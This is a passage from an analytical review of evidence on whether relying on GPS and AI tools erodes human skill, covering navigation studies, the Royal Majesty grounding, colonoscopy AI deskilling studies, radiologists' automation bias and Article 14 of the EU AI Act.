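This argument works only if people's self-ratings are a fair guide to their ability, and in this study they were not. The ratings were unrelated to every measure in the second maze. In the first, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did slightly worse once the paths were rearranged. Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that such people may have a false sense of confidence. If so, a driver with a poor spatial memory could depend on GPS for years and still report a good sense of direction, which is the possibility the ratings were supposed to rule out. The argument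 is even weaker in the follow-up, where the correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating had an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which includes almost every possible correlation.

Dahmani and Bohbot call a causal effect likely but warn against strong conclusions, and the warning seems the better summary of their evidence. Their study gives some support to the idea that less practice lowers unaided skill, but it can't separate that effect from differences between people who choose to use GPS a lot and people who don't.

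An experiment could test whether GPS use weakens navigation skills by giving some people GPS for months and withholding it from others. *GPS use and navigation ability*, a review by Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), describes one study that came close. Participants used smart glasses with GPS for about three hours a week over three months, with no significant effect on their wayfinding or their sense of which way things lay. But the reviewers rated the study as having a high risk of bias, and three hours a week may be too little to weaken a skill.

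### Knowledge, confidence and wayfinding

Miola and colleagues found 23 studies and pooled 81 results from 18 of them. People who used GPS more knew slightly less about their surroundings (a correlation of −0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to −0.08) and rated their sense of direction somewhat lower (−0.25, from −0.39 to −0.12). GPS use was not significantly related to wayfinding, which means choosing and following a route to a destination (0.07, from −0.28 to 0.41). That interval is wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

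Eight of the nine experiments behind the review's account of wayfinding tested people while they were using GPS, so the result offers little reassurance about how well people find their way without it. Miola and colleagues themselves point out the lack of evidence on this.

The figure for knowledge of surroundings combines experiments with correlational studies. Six experiments tested what people had learned about a place after travelling through it with GPS or by other means. Two found that GPS users had learned less, two found that they did better on at least one measure, and two found no difference. In one of the experiments where GPS users did better, they could still use the GPS during the test. All five correlational studies found that heavier GPS users did worse. The most consistent evidence comes from studies that can't show whether GPS use is the cause, and the experiments mostly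 concern failure to learn a particular place.

The review suggests that people who are unsure of their sense of direction may use GPS more and become less able to navigate as a result. Other studies link GPS use more to confidence than to ability. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) tested 822 people in the United States, many more than Dahmani and Bohbot did. They found no link between reliance on GPS and performance in Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game whose scores predict how well people find their way in real places.

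A study of older drivers, *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, found that those who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective navigation tests. The paper suggests that these drivers may have formed their skills before GPS was common, so using it later made little difference. That would fit with the pilots who kept the hand-eye skills they had mastered early, but it would give no reason to expect the same of people who have never driven without GPS. However, the game players were 26 on average, so many of them had probably grown up with navigation apps.

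### The Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The following night it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the error in the ship's position to a cable.

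About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its compass heading and its speed. The autopilot treated these estimates as satellite positions and stopped correcting for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west. The NTSB says the crew failed to notice for more than 34 hours, though by its own timeline about 33 and a half hours passed between the cable failure and the grounding.

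The equipment gave little warning. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' main console. The installer had not connected a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark.

The autopilot had its own alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead reckoning. On earlier voyages it had usually gone off when the satellite signal dropped out, and the officers had come to depend on it. This time the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

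That left the people on the bridge, who had several independent ways to check the ship's position:

- Loran-C, a second positioning system that uses radio signals from land, was working and showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.
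- The crew normally set the depth alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the ship, but they had left it at the harbour setting of zero. At 3 metres it might have warned them 40 minutes before the grounding.
- The chief officer saw a buoy on radar about when and where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He did not confirm it by eye, and it was probably a different buoy 15 miles away. The second officer, who took over the watch from him, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had.
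- Lookouts reported high red lights, which ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged both reports and did nothing.

The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the positions from the GPS, so the chart was not an independent check.

Lost skill is a poor explanation for most of this. When the ship suddenly veered, the captain ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar at a longer range and saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. The captain had been at sea for 32 years and the chief officer since 1971, and both had served for years on passenger ships built in the 1950s. None of the officers had worked on a bridge this automated before. The second officer had been a licensed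 officer for about a decade but had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier, so its automation had little time to wear down his skills.

The chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on board and may have lost some skill, though nobody tested him. But the checks he and his colleagues missed were elementary, such as comparing two sets of coordinates or looking up a light on a chart, and they could have stopped making them long before they forgot how. The NTSB blamed over-reliance on the automation, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act. It suggested that after three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary.

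### When a lost skill does harm

A driver whose sense of direction has faded loses little while the phone works. If it stops working, the driver knows at once and can read the signs or ask someone. People may therefore no longer have much need to plan routes themselves for everyday trips, just as few people need to do long division by hand.

Losing a skill does more harm when people need that skill to tell whether the tool is right. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of Inuit travellers, who traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and the sky. In parts of northern Canada, the direct route that a GPS device suggests is rarely the best one, because the device doesn't consider safety. A traveller who can't read the conditions could end up in danger by following the device, even if it is accurate.

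The crew of the Royal Majesty could safely leave the steering to the autopilot as long as somebody could tell when the ship was in the wrong place. Noticing such an error takes much less skill than navigating across open ocean without instruments, so that ability may also take less practice to maintain, provided that people actually check.

The same distinction applies to AI. A programmer who forgets how to write routine code may do little harm if automated tests catch the AI's mistakes, but a rater may be the only check on an answer that no program can verify. Adding a second AI model as a judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both models learned the same error, their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right, just as the agreement between the Royal Majesty's two dead-reckoned positions didn't show that the ship was on course.

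## Colonoscopy with and without AI

Hospitals record what doctors find during colonoscopies, and some use AI on some days but not others. Researchers can therefore compare how well doctors do without AI before and after they start using it. In 2025 a Polish study reported that experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths without AI after they had started using it. The study became the most discussed field evidence of AI deskilling, but the doctors may have been paying less attention rather than losing skill, and their patients had also changed. Studies in Japan and Norway have since found no decline.

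### Adenomas and the box on the screen

Adenomas are growths in the lining of the large bowel that can turn into cancer. To find them, a specially trained doctor, or endoscopist, passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. The endoscopist can often remove an adenoma on the spot, but small and flat ones are easy to overlook. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* reports that endoscopists miss 20 to 26% of adenomas in routine practice.

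The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to later develop or die of bowel cancer. The rate also depends on the patients' age and sex, since adenomas are more common in older people and men.

Detection software analyses the camera's video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel lining. Developers train the software on many colonoscopy images and videos that people have annotated. The endoscopist still has to bring the whole lining into view and decide what to remove.

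Controlled trials mostly show that endoscopists find more adenomas with AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of 685 patients in which the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without, with the gain mainly in adenomas smaller than 10 mm. Studies of routine practice have often found smaller gains or none.

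### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed AI detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The study compared diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures after installation. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

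| Colonoscopies without AI | Before installation (795) | After installation (648) | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma | 28.4% (226) | 22.4% (145) | −6.0 points (−10.5 to −1.6) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.01) |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | about 0 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Cancer | 0.8% (6) | 1.2% (8) | not significant |

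*Results from Budzyń and colleagues. Advanced adenomas are those that are large or closer to becoming cancer.*

After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after installation (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). On days when the software was on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734). This rate was 2.9 percentage points higher than their rate without AI in the same months, a difference that could be due to chance, and still lower than their rate before they had any AI.

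Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that if using AI lowers endoscopists' unassisted detection, the many trials that compare AI-assisted colonoscopies with unassisted ones exaggerate AI's benefit. Zhou replies that this claim is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's unassisted group had been using AI.

In a commentary published with the study, Omer Ahmad of University College London called it "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling, as quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. That description is justified only if the fall was real, AI caused it, and the endoscopists lost skill.

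### Other changes that winter

More of the patients were men after installation (45% against 38%), which should have raised the detection rate, but the patients were also younger (median age 59 against 62), which should have lowered it. The endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

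A larger change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas than other patients of the same age and sex.

Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that the endoscopists may also have been tired or rushed because they had nearly twice as many procedures to do. But that figure counts only diagnostic colonoscopies. If many of the extra ones replaced screening appointments, the total workload rose by much less. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, an analysis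 of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, also provides some evidence against tiredness. Without AI, endoscopists there detected adenomas about as often in their later procedures of the day (40.9%) as in the first three (39.4%).

Rushing is harder to rule out, because the Polish study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the lining while pulling the camera back. Zhou also points out that it is unclear from the paper whether the centres had randomly assigned all the patients examined without AI after installation. If staff had steered patients who were likely to have adenomas towards AI days, the other days would look worse. But that could explain only part of the fall. Over all days after installation, with and without AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 24.0% of patients, well below the 28.4% before installation. If the patients had fewer adenomas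 to find, detection would fall on both kinds of day.

The five women among the 19 endoscopists account for most of the drop. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26%. The centres with the highest rates before installing AI also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, in which more ordinary results tend to follow unusually good ones.

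*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a statistically significant fall in adenomas per colonoscopy or in the detection of advanced adenomas. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell by 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and this measure needs a larger sample because it varies more between patients. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the confidence interval allows for a fall of nearly half. Endoscopists who searched less well would also be more likely to miss small adenomas than large ones.

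The change in patients is the study's most serious problem. Using AI could plausibly have lowered unaided performance, but the estimated drop of six points may be far too large.

### Lost skill or less effort

Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists had little chance to lose skill through lack of practice. They performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first, and still had to watch the screen and handle the camera during hundreds of assisted ones. By comparison, the pilots whose cognitive skills declined in the 1971 experiment had not flown for four months. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

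Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who over-rely on AI may be "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Such an endoscopist could still recognise an adenoma but would not search for it as hard. Reduced effort and lost skill both differ from following a wrong suggestion, which can mislead radiologists, because the software made no suggestions during the colonoscopies without AI.

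Two letters to the journal describe how such habits might form. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists who can rely on the software may pay less attention to spotting polyps and more to exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a growth. If so, some parts of their work should have improved, but the study did not measure them. In the other letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy video when AI was on. They worry that endoscopists are learning to look for the software's markings instead of for polyps. Someone with that habit might also scan less of the picture on a day when no markings appear.

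The difference between lost skill and reduced effort matters for AI training, because detection software learns from images that people have labelled. An endoscopist who could no longer recognise flat adenomas would also miss them when labelling images. One who had only become less watchful on days without AI might still label them well, since an annotator can pause the video and knows that the only task is to find growths. Better pay or closer checking could restore effort quickly, but would not bring back a lost skill.

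Researchers could distinguish lost skill from reduced effort by testing endoscopists on the same recorded colonoscopies before they start using AI and again several months later, with a reward for every adenoma they find. If they did worse the second time despite the reward, they would probably have lost skill. During routine colonoscopies, withdrawal times and eye movements would show whether endoscopists were searching less thoroughly or looking straight at adenomas without recognising them. The timing of changes would also help, because effort can drop within days and recover as soon as endoscopists stop using the software, whereas a skill lost through disuse should decline gradually and need practice to return.

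To rule out a change in patients, a study would need to assign some endoscopists at random to work without AI while others used it over the same months, as in the staggered trial that Wang and Baiocchi propose. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

### Three years at a Japanese centre

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had detection software in half of its examination rooms, so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it, much as in Poland. The researchers matched patients in the two kinds of room on their recorded characteristics, leaving 2,356 patients in each group. According to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026),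 53 endoscopists took part.

The researchers divided the endoscopists into those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced and those who had found them in fewer. They then tracked each group's detection rate with a running total that rises when results are above a target and falls when they are below it. Without AI, the first group continued to improve and the second showed no significant change.

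This is some reassurance against a large fall over a much longer period than the Polish study covered. But nobody in the study worked entirely without AI, so there is no way to know how much the endoscopists would have improved in three years anyway. Growing experience could have hidden a modest loss. The study also left out procedures by novices, so it can't address failure to learn. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called it the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, while noting that developers of the software were among the researchers. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but everyone in that study was highly experienced.)

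Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, interpreted the same data differently. The reported rates of high-grade adenomas, whose cells are close to cancer, were 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. The rates of invasive cancer were 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it. Henry and East suggested that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial growths so that they overlook dangerous ones. They also argued that the adenoma detection rate predicts cancer because it reflects how carefully an endoscopist inspects the bowel. If software raises the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas, the rate may no longer measure that care.

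Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small: 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers without AI, compared with 72 and 16 with it. These counts also show that the percentages exaggerate the difference. With 2,356 patients in each group, 79 high-grade adenomas would come to 3.4%, not 4.6%. The percentages seem to be shares of all the growths found, and endoscopists found more growths with AI. Finding more small growths lowers the dangerous share even if the endoscopist misses nothing. Per patient, high-grade adenomas were about equally common in the two groups. Cancers were still nearly twice as common without AI, but that comparison is based on 47 cases.

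The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and Okumura's group argued that endoscopists would not need AI to see cancers that large. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching had missed. That is plausible, but it weakens their main result, because such differences could also hide a decline in unaided detection.

Both sides agreed that nobody yet knew whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents cancer. HMP Global Learning Network has since reported on an analysis of US records. In the AI era, 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21% before it. Other aspects of care may also have changed between the two periods. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) notes that no randomised trial has shown a reduction in cancer.

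### What happened when Norwegian clinics removed the AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six of them had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which they could record without waiting for laboratory results.

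| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |

*Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm, from Pedersen and colleagues.*

The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 for the experienced endoscopists (0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 for the less experienced ones (0.79 to 1.34). Neither group's unaided performance clearly changed, although both intervals allow for a fall of about five points. The apparent rise among the less experienced endoscopists came largely from a change in who did the procedures, since three of the seven performed 25 or fewer in the last phase.

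Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because of when each study measured performance. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any harmful effect may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. This fits reduced effort better than lost skill, because people are likely to search carefully again when they know that the software isn't coming back.

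The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may never have depended on the software, though. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant to use it. They would then have had little chance to lose skill by relying on it, so their stable results are weak evidence about endoscopists who rely heavily on AI.

The concern for the less experienced group is that AI may keep them from learning. They clearly found more polyps with AI. But in the last phase, on average about 24 months after they started, they performed no better without AI than they had before it was introduced, once the analysis adjusted for who did the procedures. There was no comparison group that trained entirely without AI, so nobody can tell whether the software held them back. They may have had little left to learn, since an earlier study found that trainees'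 detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI with those who had trained without it, and reported that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. But the study used past records from only six endoscopists, so differences in individual ability could easily account for the result.

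### The Veterans Affairs study

The largest recent study of detection software shows that assisted results can improve while unaided skill remains unknown. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and co-authors, 2026) used records from the US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for military veterans. The agency gave devices to 42 randomly selected facilities between October 2022 and February 2023, and 97 others served as controls. The records cover more than 334,000 colonoscopies by 816 endoscopists.

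The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the control facilities, which did not have them. Endoscopists at the control facilities could not have become worse through using the devices there, so the benefit was not the kind of artefact that Budzyń and colleagues suspected in earlier trials.

The study can't show how the endoscopists' unaided performance changed, because the records don't include when they used AI. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes a survey in which about three-quarters of 124 participating endoscopists said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies. The 54.9% therefore covers mostly assisted procedures and an unknown number of unassisted ones.

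The published overall rate of 54.9% is consistent with either a drop or almost no change in how often endoscopists found adenomas without AI. Suppose they used AI in 80% of procedures. If they found adenomas in 57% of those patients, they would have found them in only 46.5% of the rest, down from 50.7% before the devices arrived. If they found adenomas in 56% of those patients, the rate without AI would have been 50.5%, almost the same as before.

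Dominitz and colleagues therefore consider it undetermined whether the devices cause deskilling. A quarter of the surveyed endoscopists worried about relying on the devices too much, and Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that trainees might learn to look for green boxes rather than polyps. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy devices for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. It could still measure unaided performance by switching the devices off on randomly chosen days and recording the dates. But once every facility has them, it will no longer have a control group of endoscopists who work entirely without AI.

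## Radiologists shown wrong AI suggestions

Several radiology experiments show doctors wrong AI suggestions and record whether they follow them, whereas the colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors do with the software off. Most of the radiology experiments compare beginners with experts, so they bear on the fourth step of the argument, that people with less skill make worse judgements. More experienced radiologists usually follow wrong suggestions less often, but in the best-known experiment even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. Nobody has run such a test on radiologists whose skill has declined.

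### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

Radiologists grade a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Categories 1 and 2 mean that nothing looks worrying, 3 usually leads to an early repeat scan, and 4 and 5 are suspicious enough to consider a biopsy. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but were controlled by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

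| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Share of mammograms placed in the correct category, from Dratsch and colleagues.*

The five very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. When the AI's suggestions were right, their accuracy was less than three percentage points higher than the beginners'. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss how much better they were at grading mammograms that the tool got wrong. Suppose the tool were wrong on one mammogram in 100 and both groups performed as they did in the experiment. Overall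 accuracy would be 79.1% for the beginners and 81.9% for the very experienced radiologists, although the latter would correctly grade more than twice as many of the mammograms that the tool got wrong. An AI developer who scores raters on a random sample of their assisted work would have the same problem.

The gap between the columns overstates the harm done by wrong advice. Each radiologist saw right suggestions on some mammograms and wrong ones on others, and the comparison does not include their unaided performance on either set. Right suggestions probably account for part of the gap by raising accuracy, and the radiologists might have made some of the errors without AI.

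### False alarms on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with commercial detection software and once without, at least four weeks apart, for a total of 360 readings. They were looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst and cause dangerous bleeding. Ten of the scans contained at least one false alarm, where the software had marked a normal blood vessel as an aneurysm.

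The three inexperienced readers had spent a year or less in neuroradiology. Without AI, they rated the places where the software gave false alarms as certainly clear 19 times out of 30. When they saw the false alarms, they gave that rating only 7 times, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. Three board-certified radiologists rated the places certainly clear 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Three specialists in neuroradiology gave that rating 19 times both with and without AI.

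However, the inexperienced readers had good reason to follow the software. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The specialists had little to gain, since they found 94% on their own. A beginner who is less accurate than the software may do better overall by deferring to it, even if that means accepting its mistakes, so a tendency to follow AI is not always poor judgement.

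The experiment may also exaggerate how long that trust would last. Before the test, the radiologists saw five sample cases in which every mark was correct, and half of the test scans had no false alarm. Kim and colleagues assume that in routine use 2% of patients would have an aneurysm and the software would perform about as well as published systems. On those figures, only about one flagged scan in ten would contain a real aneurysm. (Kim and colleagues report one in nine because they divide the true findings by the false ones instead of by all the findings.) Beginners who saw nine false alarms for every aneurysm would probably learn to doubt the marks.

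### Cancers that the AI missed

Kim's team did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm, although many of the readers assumed it rarely would. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a test of such misses in mammography, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

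Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at these cases slightly less closely, fixing their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with the large fall in detection, so the readers may have looked straight at some of the cancers and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that they were harmless.

False alarms had the opposite effect from the one in the aneurysm study. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had marked, the readers correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with AI and 21% without it. One explanation is that the tool gave each mark a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured readers even though the study counted the mark as a false alarm. On a normal mammogram that AuntMinnie reproduces, the three marks had scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two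 did with the tool.

The published results do not compare readers by experience. But Sánchez notes that all ten read mammograms for Britain's National Health Service, so the tool's omissions affected even people who do this work professionally.

### Residents and a language model's risk estimates

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training as specialists. The residents read 15 written breast cases that ChatGPT had generated and two radiologists had checked. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and the researchers prepared a right and a wrong version. The ten early-stage residents chose the correct next step 77.3% of the time when the estimates were right and 45.3% when they were wrong. The rate for the ten advanced residents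 barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

The fourth- and fifth-year residents probably resisted bad advice better than radiologists with 15 years' experience because the advice they received was easier to check. Their cases described the findings in words, so they didn't have to recognise them in an image, and the wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the right ones. The residents also answered online, without supervision or a time limit. In Dratsch's experiment, the radiologists could check a suggestion only by interpreting the mammogram themselves.

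When residents had placed a case in the right BI-RADS group despite the AI's wrong estimate, they still followed its advice about what to do next 19.4% of the time. A rater could similarly see what is wrong with an answer and then approve it because an AI judge did.

Both this study and Dratsch's planted errors. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, instead showed ten residents a commercial tool's ordinary output. The residents graded 223 breasts without the tool, then again four weeks later with its findings and their own earlier answers. They changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings, with 131 changes moving closer to the experts' answer and 80 moving further away. Their confidence rose in 16.7% of readings, while exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. Nobody did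 the second reading without AI, so the residents might have made some of these changes anyway.

### Is it skill that protects experts?

The planted errors make these experiments a poor way to estimate how often radiologists go wrong in practice. Dratsch's simulated AI was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms, far more often than the tools hospitals use, and no patient depended on the answers. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women gives a better idea of the overall effect. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. If radiologists using AI had been missing many cancers, more would have come to light between screenings, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. Any over-reliance on AI in that trial did not outweigh the benefit.

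A more serious limit for the deskilling argument is that all the comparisons are between different people. Veterans know more than residents, but they also have more confidence and more standing to disagree, and many learned to read scans before AI was available. Radiologists who struggled may have left the field. Any of these differences could help explain why veterans follow wrong suggestions less often.

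The explanation matters because a deskilled expert differs from a beginner and can stay confident after losing skill, as Gillen's pilots seem to have done. If veterans resist bad advice because they can see that it is wrong, they should follow it more often once they lose that ability. If they resist because they are confident, they might keep overruling the AI after their skill has faded, and would then reject good advice as well as bad.

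An experiment described by Sánchez favours the explanation based on skill. Physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels. This suggests that people rely on advice when they are unsure of the answer, whoever gives it. A direct test would be to give the same radiologists wrong suggestions before and after a year of heavy AI use, and measure their unaided performance both times.

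### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law already treats over-reliance on AI as a problem. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

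Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it wrongly places the duty on the company that provides the system, because the bias arises where people use the system, and partly from their motivation and the way their organisation works. The organisation using the system has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence. Enforcement would also be difficult, because proving that somebody relied too much on an AI requires knowing the right answer, which is unknown for many decisions.

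An earlier opinion from the European Parliament also warned that people who trust AI over their own judgement miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills, which is close to deskilling. Article 14 itself covers only over-reliance. An overseer could be aware of automation bias and still lack the skill to recognise a mistake, and the article does not call for tests of unaided performance. It also concerns systems in use, so it does not protect the raters whose labels train a model.

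The article does not apply yet because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, though a separate provision applies to those meant for public authorities. Radiology software may also face lighter requirements. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reported that the provisional deal in May included a way to limit the Act's requirements where medical-device law already has similar ones.

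### Does awareness help?

Knowing that AI can be wrong is not enough to prevent over-reliance. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who received language-model suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect without removing it. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In the Turkish study, early-stage residents had less confidence in the wrong estimates than in the right ones, but still followed many of the wrong ones.

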